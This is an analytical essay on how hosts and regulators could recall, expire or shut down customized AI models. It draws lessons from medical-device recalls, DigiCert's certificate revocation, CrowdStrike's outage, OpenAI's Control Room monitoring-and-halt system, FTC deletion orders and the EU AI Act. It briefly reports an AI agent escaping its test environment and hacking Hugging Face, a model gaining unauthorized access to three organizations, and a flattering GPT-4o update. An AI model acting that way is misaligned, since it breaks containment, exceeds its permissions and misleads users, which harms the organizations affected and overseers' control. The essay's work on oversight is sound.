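Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorized through August 2024. The devices came from the same FDA list the first study used, so this study isn't an independent check on it. They found that 43 had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorization. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose records didn't show whether one was done.

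The seemingly large gap shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences. Missing information about a study was then associated with a 39% higher recall rate, with a plausible range from 16% lower to 252% higher. The researchers treated an 80% probability of an effect as sufficient evidence, which is a low bar. Clinical testing may well prevent recalls, but these data leave considerable doubt about how many.

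Two other results are more relevant to customized models. Software sold on its own had a recall rate of 2.1%, compared with 12.1% for software combined with hardware, so many of the recalls in both studies may have had little to do with AI. Usage problems, in which people didn't use a device as the manufacturer expected, were reported for 31 devices, 12 of which had been recalled. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems can arise when a device is used in settings unlike the original ones. An insurer would risk the same problem if it trained a model on car claims and then used it to assess storm damage to houses.

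### Cautious repair as an excuse for delay

The pacemaker case supports the principle that a manufacturer or host should weigh the risk of the remedy against the risk of the fault. But the company making that judgment has an interest in avoiding a recall, which is expensive and embarrassing, and it can nearly always find some danger in a repair to justify that choice.

The timing of the Abbott recall partly supports this objection. The pacemaker firmware arrived a year after Muddy Waters' report, and the defibrillator firmware followed in April 2018. Naked Security says the company fought and litigated before it "begrudgingly" issued the fix. Some of that time must have gone into writing and testing the firmware, and the dates alone don't show whether the rest was careful work or stalling. In Lee and colleagues' sample, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the study ended, 20 of them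 after more than three years. An open recall doesn't prove delay either, since the Abbott recall stayed open for almost three years while the firmware was available the whole time.

FDA's rules reduce the problem by having the agency evaluate the hazard. They also let a company begin a recall before FDA has finished reviewing its plan, so the company can't justify a delay by saying it is waiting for approval. For most uses of customized models, no comparable agency oversees the company hosting them, and customers would have to rely on an outside reviewer or on their contracts.

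When a remedy is dangerous, a company can be justified in choosing a gentler one, but it should still disclose the fault. Abbott wrote to doctors even though most of the affected devices would go without the update for years. Some of the doctors then didn't pass the news on to their patients. John Mandrola, a cardiologist in Kentucky, told the Journal he would discuss the update only if a patient asked. An insurer might be just as reluctant to tell policyholders about a faulty claims model, so the provider's notice should specify whom the insurer needs to inform.

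A company can also restrict a product while it works on the repair, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways. For defibrillators that couldn't take the 2018 update, doctors could switch off radio communication, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*. Dick Cheney's doctors had disabled the wireless features of his heart device in 2007, when he was vice president. Switching off the radio prevents the attack, but doctors can no longer spot problems remotely.

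### Approving repairs in advance

Much of the delay in a repair comes from deciding what to change, how to test it and who has to agree. For AI-enabled devices, FDA lets manufacturers settle these questions early through a predetermined change control plan, which they submit with the application for the device. If FDA authorizes the plan, a manufacturer that follows it can later make the changes it describes without a new application. Any other significant change still needs FDA's review.

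In its guidance, FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and send out the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and combined. For example, a company whose software finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more nodules than the old one.

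A host and its customer could agree on a similar plan when they train a derivative. The following plan for the claims model uses invented numbers.

| Part of the plan | What it could specify |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | A new filter, a return to a saved checkpoint, or the same adapter on a corrected base |
| Changes not covered | A base with a different architecture, or a new use such as detecting fraud |
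| Tests | At least 900 of 1,000 saved claims correct, no more than 20 new mistakes, and payments for similar claims within 2% across neighborhoods |
| Known risks | The filter blocks sound claims, or the adapter carries an old bias to the corrected base |
| Release | 5% of claims for two days, then the rest |
| Old version | The host keeps it for 90 days and brings it back only if the repair proves more harmful than the fault |
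| Failed test | Claims go to adjusters until the insurer approves another repair |

The combined assessment matters because one repair can make another part riskier, as happened with the woman's defibrillator. A new filter and a corrected base model might each pass separately with 15 new mistakes in 1,000 claims, but together exceed the limit of 20.

Neither side can list faults that nobody has found yet, so the plan has to cover kinds of repair rather than specific faults. It should also give the insurer a day or two to add test claims that involve a newly found fault, such as hail claims if the model has been misjudging hail damage.

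## Software kill switches and DigiCert's mass revocation of certificates

Abbott's patients had years to decide on the pacemaker update, but companies that issue website certificates must revoke a faulty one within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, even if the customer isn't ready. In July 2024 one of these companies, DigiCert, had to revoke more than 83,000 certificates and missed the deadline. Its customers hadn't caused the fault, and some ran services the public depended on. A host that had to switch off hundreds of derivatives would be in much the same position.

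### Website certificates and their two deadlines

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must confirm that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server presents a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority, such as DigiCert, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust.

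A certificate authority can't take back a certificate it has issued, because a customer such as a bank keeps it on its own server. To revoke the certificate, the authority adds its serial number to a public list. Browsers that check the list will refuse the connection, but other browsers will still accept the certificate. Hosted models don't have this weakness, because the provider keeps the model on its own servers and can stop serving it.

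The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organization of certificate authorities and browser makers. Until 2018, they required revocation within 24 hours for any of 15 problems. The Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) extended the deadline to five days for less urgent problems. Authorities must still revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its encryption key is stolen or if there is evidence that their check of who controls the site is unreliable.

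Browser makers enforce the rules by ceasing to trust an authority, which can destroy its business. About a month before DigiCert's mass revocation, Google Chrome announced that it would stop trusting the authority Entrust. Many of Entrust's failures had been late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a critical blog post about the DigiCert case.

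### DigiCert's missed deadline

A customer can prove that it controls a site by adding a random code from DigiCert to the site's records in the domain name system, the internet's address book. In one version of this check, the code has to start with an underscore, which DigiCert had sometimes left out. Some companies let users create their own addresses, such as alice.example.com, but ordinary addresses can't start with an underscore. Without the underscore, a user might have created an address that matched the code and obtained a certificate for all of example.com.

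There was little reason to think anyone had done this, but the check was unreliable, so the 24-hour deadline applied. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* gives totals of 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, or about 12 certificates per customer. The timeline below comes from *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker.

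| Time in 2024 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 29, 02:17 | DigiCert files a first report on the fault |
| July 29, 22:36 | It has a list of affected certificates and gives customers 24 hours |
| July 30, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| July 30, 19:01 | The court grants the order |
| July 30, 19:52 | DigiCert extends the deadline to August 3 |
| August 1 | It gives up trying to decide who deserves the extension |
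| August 3, 19:30 | It has revoked all the affected website certificates |

More than 20 hours passed between the first report and the notice to customers. Only one team at DigiCert had access to search the certificate data, and it wasn't readily available when the company discovered the fault. DigiCert counted its 24-hour revocation deadline from when it had the list of affected certificates, which some commenters thought generous.

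Many customers didn't see the revocation notice in time. Some took the email for a phishing attempt, and a banner on DigiCert's website reached only those who logged in. Most customers had no software for replacing certificates automatically, and even some who did couldn't finish in a day.

DigiCert at first refused every request for more time, so it kept no record of who had a good reason. When it later allowed delays, it meant to limit them to exceptional cases, but many customers reported exceptional circumstances. Its staff couldn't review these claims and help with replacements at the same time. DigiCert eventually gave everyone who hadn't finished until August 3, about 117 hours after the notice.

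A host can avoid both problems if its staff can search the job records at any hour and already know which customers can't lose service. Staff can judge a hospital's case for more time much more easily in advance than during a recall, alongside thousands of others.

### The court order

Alegeus, a customer that runs a payment platform for healthcare benefits, sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract and obtained a temporary restraining order postponing the replacement of its certificates by up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. Such an order stops a party from acting until the court can consider the matter properly, and a court can issue one after hearing only one side.

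Alegeus had to meet four conditions. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from an industry meeting, summarizes the grounds for each:

| Condition | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Alegeus would suffer irreparable harm | People would have trouble reaching their healthcare accounts, and Alegeus would face penalties, lawsuits and a loss of goodwill |
| It would probably win its case | The contract promised valid certificates, and improperly validated ones broke that promise |
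| The balance of harm favored it | Alegeus and millions of customers would be hurt, DigiCert wouldn't be, and the error was DigiCert's |
| The order served the public | Millions of consumers would otherwise suffer, and a seven-day delay was minor |

The second ground looks the weakest. If DigiCert had supplied invalid certificates, it owed Alegeus valid ones or money, but it doesn't follow that Alegeus could keep using the invalid ones. The court also hadn't received all the contract documents. According to the blog post, the main agreement had an entire-agreement clause and no relevant terms on revocation. DigiCert's published subscriber terms let it revoke certificates without notice when industry standards require it, and the company later confirmed that Alegeus had accepted terms giving DigiCert that right. A host should put its right to withdraw a model in the document a judge will read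 first.

A host would worry more about the fourth ground. A bad certificate puts people at risk of being deceived by a fake website, and those people weren't parties to the case. If the insurer sued to keep a faulty claims model running, the underpaid policyholders wouldn't be parties either.

Alegeus had one good argument, which a reader called Alex made in a comment on the blog post. The danger was that strangers might have obtained certificates for other people's sites, but Alegeus had obviously authorized its own, so DigiCert could have left those certificates in place for a few days at very little risk. The parties settled within days, and DigiCert revoked everything on August 3, so the order delayed revocation by four days at most.

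### Whether exceptions reward unprepared customers

Many security specialists were angrier about the general extension than about the court order. In *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* (Ladd, 2024), a discussion on a Mozilla mailing list, one participant argued that DigiCert should have revoked every other customer's certificates on time. He also wanted to abolish the grace period. He accepted that important systems would then fail for a while, because this would push their owners to automate and keep spares ready.

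Another participant, Matt Palmer, compared revocation to suspending a dangerous driver's license, which the authorities do without waiting for an accident or a convenient time. In his view, anyone who wants to keep using a certificate issued outside the rules has to prove that it is safe.

DigiCert's experience supports the critics' argument about incentives. DigiCert says that granting one customer a delay led many others to ask for one, and that the most common reason they gave was "not enough time". But patients who can't reach a healthcare account during an outage didn't choose their provider's software. Google's Chrome team, which says it can't grant exceptions, agreed in Rowley's thread that customers faced real difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure.

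The critics' argument is also weaker for customized models. A prepared website owner can get a new certificate in minutes, and it works exactly like the old one, but the insurer may have no equal replacement for its claims model however carefully it prepares. A host could reasonably give the insurer extra time once, on condition that it has a tested fallback before the next recall.

Since then the industry has concentrated on preparation. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) now requires each authority to have a plan for mass revocation and to test it every year. Authorities had to confirm their plans by December 1, 2025. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* set an earlier deadline of September 1 and required a final plan rather than a draft. An authority can keep its plan private but must show it to its auditors.

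*MRSP 3.0* (Wilson, 2024) describes a tougher test that Mozilla's community also discussed. Each year, an authority would revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days, though nothing was wrong with them. This would show whether customers could cope, but it would disrupt the 30 whose certificates were revoked. A host could get most of the benefit by asking volunteers to run on their fallback for an hour.

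A Chrome engineer suggested a way to reduce revocations. If a certificate authority checked each applicant by three independent methods, and one method later proved faulty, the other two would still support the certificate. DigiCert liked the idea. A host could likewise run several independent safety tests on each model, so that finding a mistake in one test wouldn't cast doubt on every model that had passed it.

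Strict deadlines apply even to faults that may have harmed no one. In April 2026 another authority, SSL.com, revoked certificates en masse because a vendor's component had performed its checks in a way that broke the rules. SSL.com said in *Compliance Update* (2026) that there was no security issue and no sign of an incorrect result. A host that promised to withdraw models by a fixed deadline would also sometimes have to disrupt customers over a technicality.

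### Certificates that expire sooner

Every certificate has an expiry date, after which browsers reject it whether or not anyone has revoked it. The maximum was 398 days until March 2026. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* set out the reductions:

| From March 15 | Longest life of a certificate | Longest reuse of a check on who controls the site |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
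| 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Apple proposed gradually reducing TLS certificate lifespans to 47 days by 2029. All four browser makers and 25 of 30 certificate authorities voted for the proposal, and nobody voted against it, according to CyberInsider's *TLS certificate lifespans to be gradually reduced to 47 days by 2029*.

Expiry limits the damage from faulty certificates even if the authority never revokes them. If the certificates' ages are spread evenly when the authority finds the fault, they will stay valid for another 199 days on average with a 398-day lifetime, but only 23.5 days with a 47-day lifetime.

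Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more frequent replacement. A company with 1,000 certificates had to replace about 920 a year at the old maximum lifetime and will have to replace almost 7,800 at the new one. Few companies can do that by hand, and the change is partly meant to push them to automate. DigiCert blamed its missed deadline mainly on customers' lack of automation, which too few had adopted even when the tools were offered for free. Software that replaces a certificate every few weeks can also replace it in an emergency if it receives a signal to do so. A newer standard, ARI, lets a certificate authority send that signal, and after the incident DigiCert promised to adopt it.

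The limit on reuse in the last column of the table also matters, because without it an authority could keep renewing a certificate based on one old check. By 2029, almost every renewal will require a new check.

### Permission to run that lapses by default

A host could give each derivative an expiry date in the same way. The provider's servers could check the date when they look up which model a request is for. About a month before the date, the host would run its current safety tests on the derivative, using the insurer's own system message, while the insurer tested it on recent claims. If the model passed, the host would set a new date. If it failed or nobody tested it, requests would go to the fallback after the expiry date.

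Each model would then undergo the newest tests. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has publicly promised to run these on models already in service. Expiry would also remove derivatives whose owners have forgotten them and might never read a recall notice.

In a recall, the host needs enough evidence of a fault to justify switching off a customer's model, whereas under expiry the model switches off unless someone has enough evidence of good behavior to keep it on, which is Palmer's burden of proof. A court might also find it harder to intervene under expiry, since it would have to order the host to renew a permission instead of telling it to wait.

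The insurer's largest cost is probably staff time. Suppose it tests the model on 200 fresh claims at each renewal, and an adjuster needs ten minutes to decide each one independently. That takes about 33 hours per renewal, or 133 hours a year with quarterly renewals and 400 with monthly ones.

False alarms are a second problem. The 100-question test described earlier fails any model with more than five wrong answers, so an acceptable model with a true error rate of 4% would have a 61% chance of failing at least one of four quarterly tests. If the host withheld renewal only after the model also failed a second test with 1,000 questions and the same 5% limit, its chance of losing renewal during the year would be about 4%. A model with a true error rate of 8% would still have almost no chance of lasting the year.

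A website owner whose certificate expires can get another, but an insurer whose permission to run a customized model expires may be unable to train a replacement, a problem OpenAI's customers will soon face. Very short permissions would therefore be a mistake for most customized models. Quarterly expiry seems reasonable for a claims model if adjusters can take over, but a hospital with no good fallback might need a year, with more monitoring during that time.

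Expiry is also too slow to handle a dangerous fault, so a host would still need a way to revoke models at once. If it relied on quarterly expiry dates alone, the affected models would keep running for about 45 days on average after it discovered the fault.

### Amazon's deletion of Kindle books

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from its customers' Kindles. A seller had offered the books in Amazon's store without owning the US rights. Amazon refunded the price, but customers who thought they owned the books found them gone without warning. A high school student who had been taking notes on *1984* sued because his notes were of little use without the text.

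Amazon had a real problem, but it could have stopped selling the books and compensated the rights holder without deleting copies that people had already bought. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid". In the settlement that fall, Amazon agreed to delete books from devices in the US only if the customer consented, the purchase was refunded or the payment failed, a court or regulator ordered it, or deletion was needed to protect the customer or the network from something like malicious code.

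The case shows how easily a company can use a technical power for a purpose its customers never had in mind. A host that can let permissions lapse could do this even less visibly. It could decline to renew the insurer's model because it wanted to sell a newer one, and call the refusal a safety decision. A list of permitted reasons, like Amazon's, would make this harder, as would showing the insurer the failed test and letting an outsider repeat it.

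An insurer builds test sets, system messages and staff instructions around its model. Like the student's notes, much of that work loses its value when the model is withdrawn, and a refund of the training fee wouldn't cover the loss.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Ten days before DigiCert's notice, the security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure. Its software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and it regularly downloads files describing what to look for. On July 19, 2024, one of these files required the software to read a 21st value when it had only 20. The software read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

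CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had reached about 8.5 million computers by then. Many of them crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand, which took days at some companies. The outage disrupted airlines and hospitals.

A faulty hosted model can't disable its customers' computers in this way, and the provider can always reach its own servers. However, restoring the model may not restore the customer's systems. If the claims model returned badly formatted answers for an hour, the insurer's software could have stalled or queued thousands of wrong payments. Restoring the old model wouldn't cancel those payments. The insurer needs a way to pause and inspect what the model has already produced, even while the model isn't working.

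A recall system could cause the same kind of failure, because a bad update to a filter or permission check that applies to every derivative could stop all of them at once. CrowdStrike now releases content updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. A host could do the same with routine filter changes and reserve immediate release for emergencies.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

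In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its own models. OpenAI's publication *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers research work, such as training, evaluation and data processing.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's description, describes how other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they detect a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time that job requests model output, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. This can be delayed because servers can keep using stored copies of earlier permissions for up to 35 seconds.

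Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. It doesn't cover the models that customers use, which run on a more centralized system that OpenAI says already has ways to take a deployment down. The 35-second figure therefore doesn't guarantee that the insurer's model could be shut down as quickly, but it suggests that the technical part of a shutdown could be very fast.

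The 35 seconds also exclude the time a person or monitoring system takes to decide to stop the job. Even a perfect switch would have saved DigiCert and OpenAI little time, because DigiCert took 20 hours to work out which certificates were affected, and OpenAI began rolling back its flattering GPT-4o update three days after the update had reached everyone.

OpenAI built Control Room so that if it fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, servers refuse every request that depends on it. That is sensible for research, where an interrupted job usually wastes only time and money. With customers' models, the same design would cut off the insurer and the hospital whenever the permission system broke down, even if nothing was wrong with their models. A host could instead let servers rely on recent permissions for about an hour during a breakdown. Each server would keep its own list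 of revoked models and continue to refuse requests for them.

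## Laws and orders that reach a model's derivatives

DigiCert was following its industry's own rules, but governments can also make a company withdraw a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models built on data they had no right to use. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down derivatives. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a company to recall a general-purpose model. Under any of these, a customer could lose its customized model because of what another company did.

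### FTC orders to delete models

The FTC accused Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever, of deceiving users about facial recognition and about what it kept from deactivated accounts. Everalbum settled in January 2021, after the app had closed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photo App Settles With FTC Over Data Used for Face Recognition* (2021).

According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, the order required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The company also had to delete face embeddings, the lists of numbers it had computed from people's faces, and what the order calls "Affected Work Product", which Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users.

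The FTC bases these orders on Section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. It objects to where the training data came from and doesn't have to find anything wrong with how the model behaves, so a company can't keep the model by repairing it or showing that it is accurate. The company would have to train a new model without that data.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion requirement an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest. Google had paid $170 million over children's data, and Facebook $5 billion over deceptive privacy controls, but both kept the algorithms they had developed with the data. A company still profits from breaking the law if the model is worth more than the fine.

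The FTC later used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its stores. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete what they had developed from its images. That requirement matters for hosted models because the company under the order may not hold the weights.

Suppose a photo app fine-tuned a hosted model on its users' pictures without permission. An FTC order would bind the app company, which would have to ask the host to delete the model, its checkpoints and any later model trained from it. The host could find these in its job records. The order would not affect other customers using the same base model, since the app's pictures never changed that model.

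If the host itself had trained the base on wrongly obtained data, the phrase "in whole or in part" would probably cover every derivative. A fully fine-tuned copy starts from the base's weights. An adapter is a less clear case because it contains none of those weights, although the host trained it against them and it can't run without them. A model distilled from the base's answers is even harder to classify. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) noted soon after the settlement that the order left open questions about its reach, including whether deletion destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only stops it from using them.

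The phrase also sets no minimum share of wrongly obtained data. If one document in a million had been wrongly obtained, a literal reading would require the host to delete the base model and hundreds of customers' models built on it. I doubt the FTC would insist on that, and since these orders are usually settlements, the company can negotiate the wording. A sensible order against a large host would give innocent customers time to move, because each extra week of use does little more harm to the people whose data the host took.

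The FTC doesn't appear to have published any check of whether the companies deleted everything, and an outsider would find it hard to tell. The lineage tests described earlier could identify a surviving descendant, but they need the original model for comparison, and the company has to destroy it. An agency that wants to check later should save the model's answers to a set of test prompts before the company deletes the model. If the model may also have treated people unfairly, investigators should test it for that before deletion.

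### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California's SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from very large models, would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The developer would have made the initial decision to shut down. Its written safety protocol had to describe when it would do so, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents involving any derivative they controlled, according to the California Legislature's bill text.

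The duty covered only those derivatives "controlled" by the developer. A developer controls a customized model on its own servers but not a downloaded copy. Control of a model on a partner's cloud is less clear and would probably have depended on their contract. Customers who spent less than $10 million on computing for fine-tuning had no duties under the bill. The insurer could therefore have lost its claims model in a shutdown without any say in the protocol.

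The best argument for including derivatives is that they share the base model's faults, so a developer that switched off only its own product could leave models with the same dangerous faults running. A developer also has to build a way to find and stop derivatives before it needs one, as DigiCert's delay showed.

Opponents, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might switch off. This was a serious objection for open models, but the bill resolved much of it by limiting the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control. Customers of hosted models already face this risk, as OpenAI's fine-tuning customers have found. The bill also told developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but it didn't require them to arrange a fallback.

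Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people were using them in high-risk settings. His criticism applies well to derivatives, since a small model used to set patients' drug doses may need a shutdown plan more than a huge one used for casual writing. It supports extending the duty to dangerous uses, but not dropping it for the largest models.

California's later law, SB 53, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports and has no equivalent shutdown duty. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law on large AI developers appear to take the same approach. A developer could voluntarily promise in its framework to shut down derivatives.

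### Recall and withdrawal in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines recall and withdrawal as separate measures, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A recall is meant to get an AI system back from the companies using it, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal is meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A company that stops selling a base model but keeps running its customers' derivatives, as Microsoft planned to do with GPT-4.1, has carried out something like a withdrawal but not a recall.

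The Act also distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4.1, from a system that someone builds with it. The company responsible for either is its "provider", so a hiring tool can have one provider for the model and another for the tool itself. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit.

| Who acts | When | What they must or can do | From |
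|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules | Must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the companies using it | December 2, 2027 |
| Company using a high-risk system | It has reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Must tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use | December 2, 2027 |
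| National authority | It finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules | Must require correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most | August 2, 2026 |
| European Commission | It considers a measure necessary and appropriate | Can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | August 2, 2026 |

The first row comes from the European Commission's *Article 20*, the third from its *Article 79* and the fourth from its *Article 93*. The first two duties begin on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

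Most of the dates for high-risk systems are later than the EU first planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in member countries. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though they were due to do so the previous August. By October, the EU had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it has since updated.

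National authorities can already use their power, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but they can't enforce high-risk rules that don't apply until December 2027. From then on, the European Commission's *Article 82* will also let them act against a high-risk system that follows every rule but still endangers people.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems probably don't apply to the insurer's claims model. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not sorting car claims. If the model underpaid policyholders in certain neighborhoods, the insurer might break discrimination or insurance law, but the AI Act wouldn't oblige anyone to recall the model.

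### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask for a recall if the measure is necessary and appropriate. The Commission doesn't need the model evaluation and "serious and substantiated concern" that are required before it can ask for mitigation of a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It may hold talks with the provider first and make the provider's commitments binding, but it doesn't have to. The provider knows which law applies, which was in doubt when the US used export controls against Fable 5.

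The Commission can enforce a request by fining a provider that ignores it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Article 93 doesn't mention derivatives, and the Act defines recall for systems but not for models. However, the Commission's guidelines treat most fine-tuned models as the original model rather than a new one. If the insurer's derivative is legally still GPT-4.1, a recall of GPT-4.1 should include it. No court has considered this, and a provider could argue that the customized version is a separate product, so a careful request would name the derivatives.

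The Commission has so far asked for information, sending its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11 a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it was new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

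In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The requests concern an OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

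Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act excludes most testing before a model goes on the market. A fault in a model that customers are already using would be much easier to bring under the Act. The Commission doesn't appear to have asked for a recall of any model yet.

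### When a customer who fine-tunes becomes a provider

A customer can become the provider of a model, of a system, or of both, and the tests are different.

For models, the European Commission asks whether the customer has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the customer doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

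A common estimate for the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 1,000 documents of 600 tokens each, in three passes. That is 1.8 million tokens and about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three million times as many. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't say whether repeated modifications add up. If they do, the insurer would have to retrain every day for about 8,000 years to reach the threshold.

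Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a model complies after a modification below the threshold. Orrick reads them as leaving the duty with the original provider, unless the customer sells the modified model under its own name. This seems right for hosted fine-tuning, because the provider runs the training job and keeps the weights. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), fine-tuning by a provider or on its behalf never creates a new model.

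The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give malicious answers by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples, which took far less than a third of the computing used in its original training. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks. They would also treat a company that substantially modifies a model as its manufacturer under EU product liability law, so it could owe compensation for defects. Their combined test fits the evidence better, but the Commission's rule makes it easier for the insurer to tell whether it is covered, because a small customer can count operations much more easily than it can predict what its training file will do.

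Hacker and Holweg also want providers to keep the base model, so that someone can test whether it causes the same harm. If it behaves well under standard conditions, they think it reasonable to blame the customization. That goes a little too far, because a base model can pass a test alone and still be part of the cause. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code corrupted GPT-4o but left GPT-4o mini looking mostly sound.

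For systems, the amount of computing is irrelevant. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

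A customer can therefore take on the heaviest duties without training anything. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that sends job descriptions and résumés to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider because it chose a high-risk purpose. The outcome is less clear if a company gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to compare candidates. Schnurr, writing for a think tank whose members include Microsoft, warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June.

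### A hiring model with a faulty base

Suppose in March 2028 the insurer uses a second fine-tuned model to rank applicants for adjusters' jobs. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the insurer is the provider of the hiring system, while the company that trained the base model is still the provider of that model. The insurer notices that applicants with foreign-sounding names get lower scores. It runs the same applications through the base model without its adapter and sees the same pattern.

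| Task | Insurer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Must investigate immediately | Must give the insurer technical access for testing, where relevant |
| Stopping the harm | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the hiring system | Has no direct duty for this particular system |
| Telling others | Must inform the national authority and any other company using the system | Must tell the insurer about known limitations and failure modes |
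| Repairing the base | Can't do it | Can do it, but Articles 20 and 25 don't require it to |

The insurer has the duty to act, but only the model provider can repair the weights. The insurer should therefore switch the system off that day and have its staff read the applications. It also has to work out which past applicants lost a fair chance. The model provider can't do this because it doesn't know whom the insurer hired.

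The July 2026 amendments to Article 25 require the model provider to share test access and failure modes. However, a provider that has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one does not owe the new provider cooperation or documentation. If the model provider's terms prohibit hiring uses, the insurer may therefore have to deal with the fault alone. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and access the supplier will give, but an insurer that ignored the supplier's terms probably has no such agreement.

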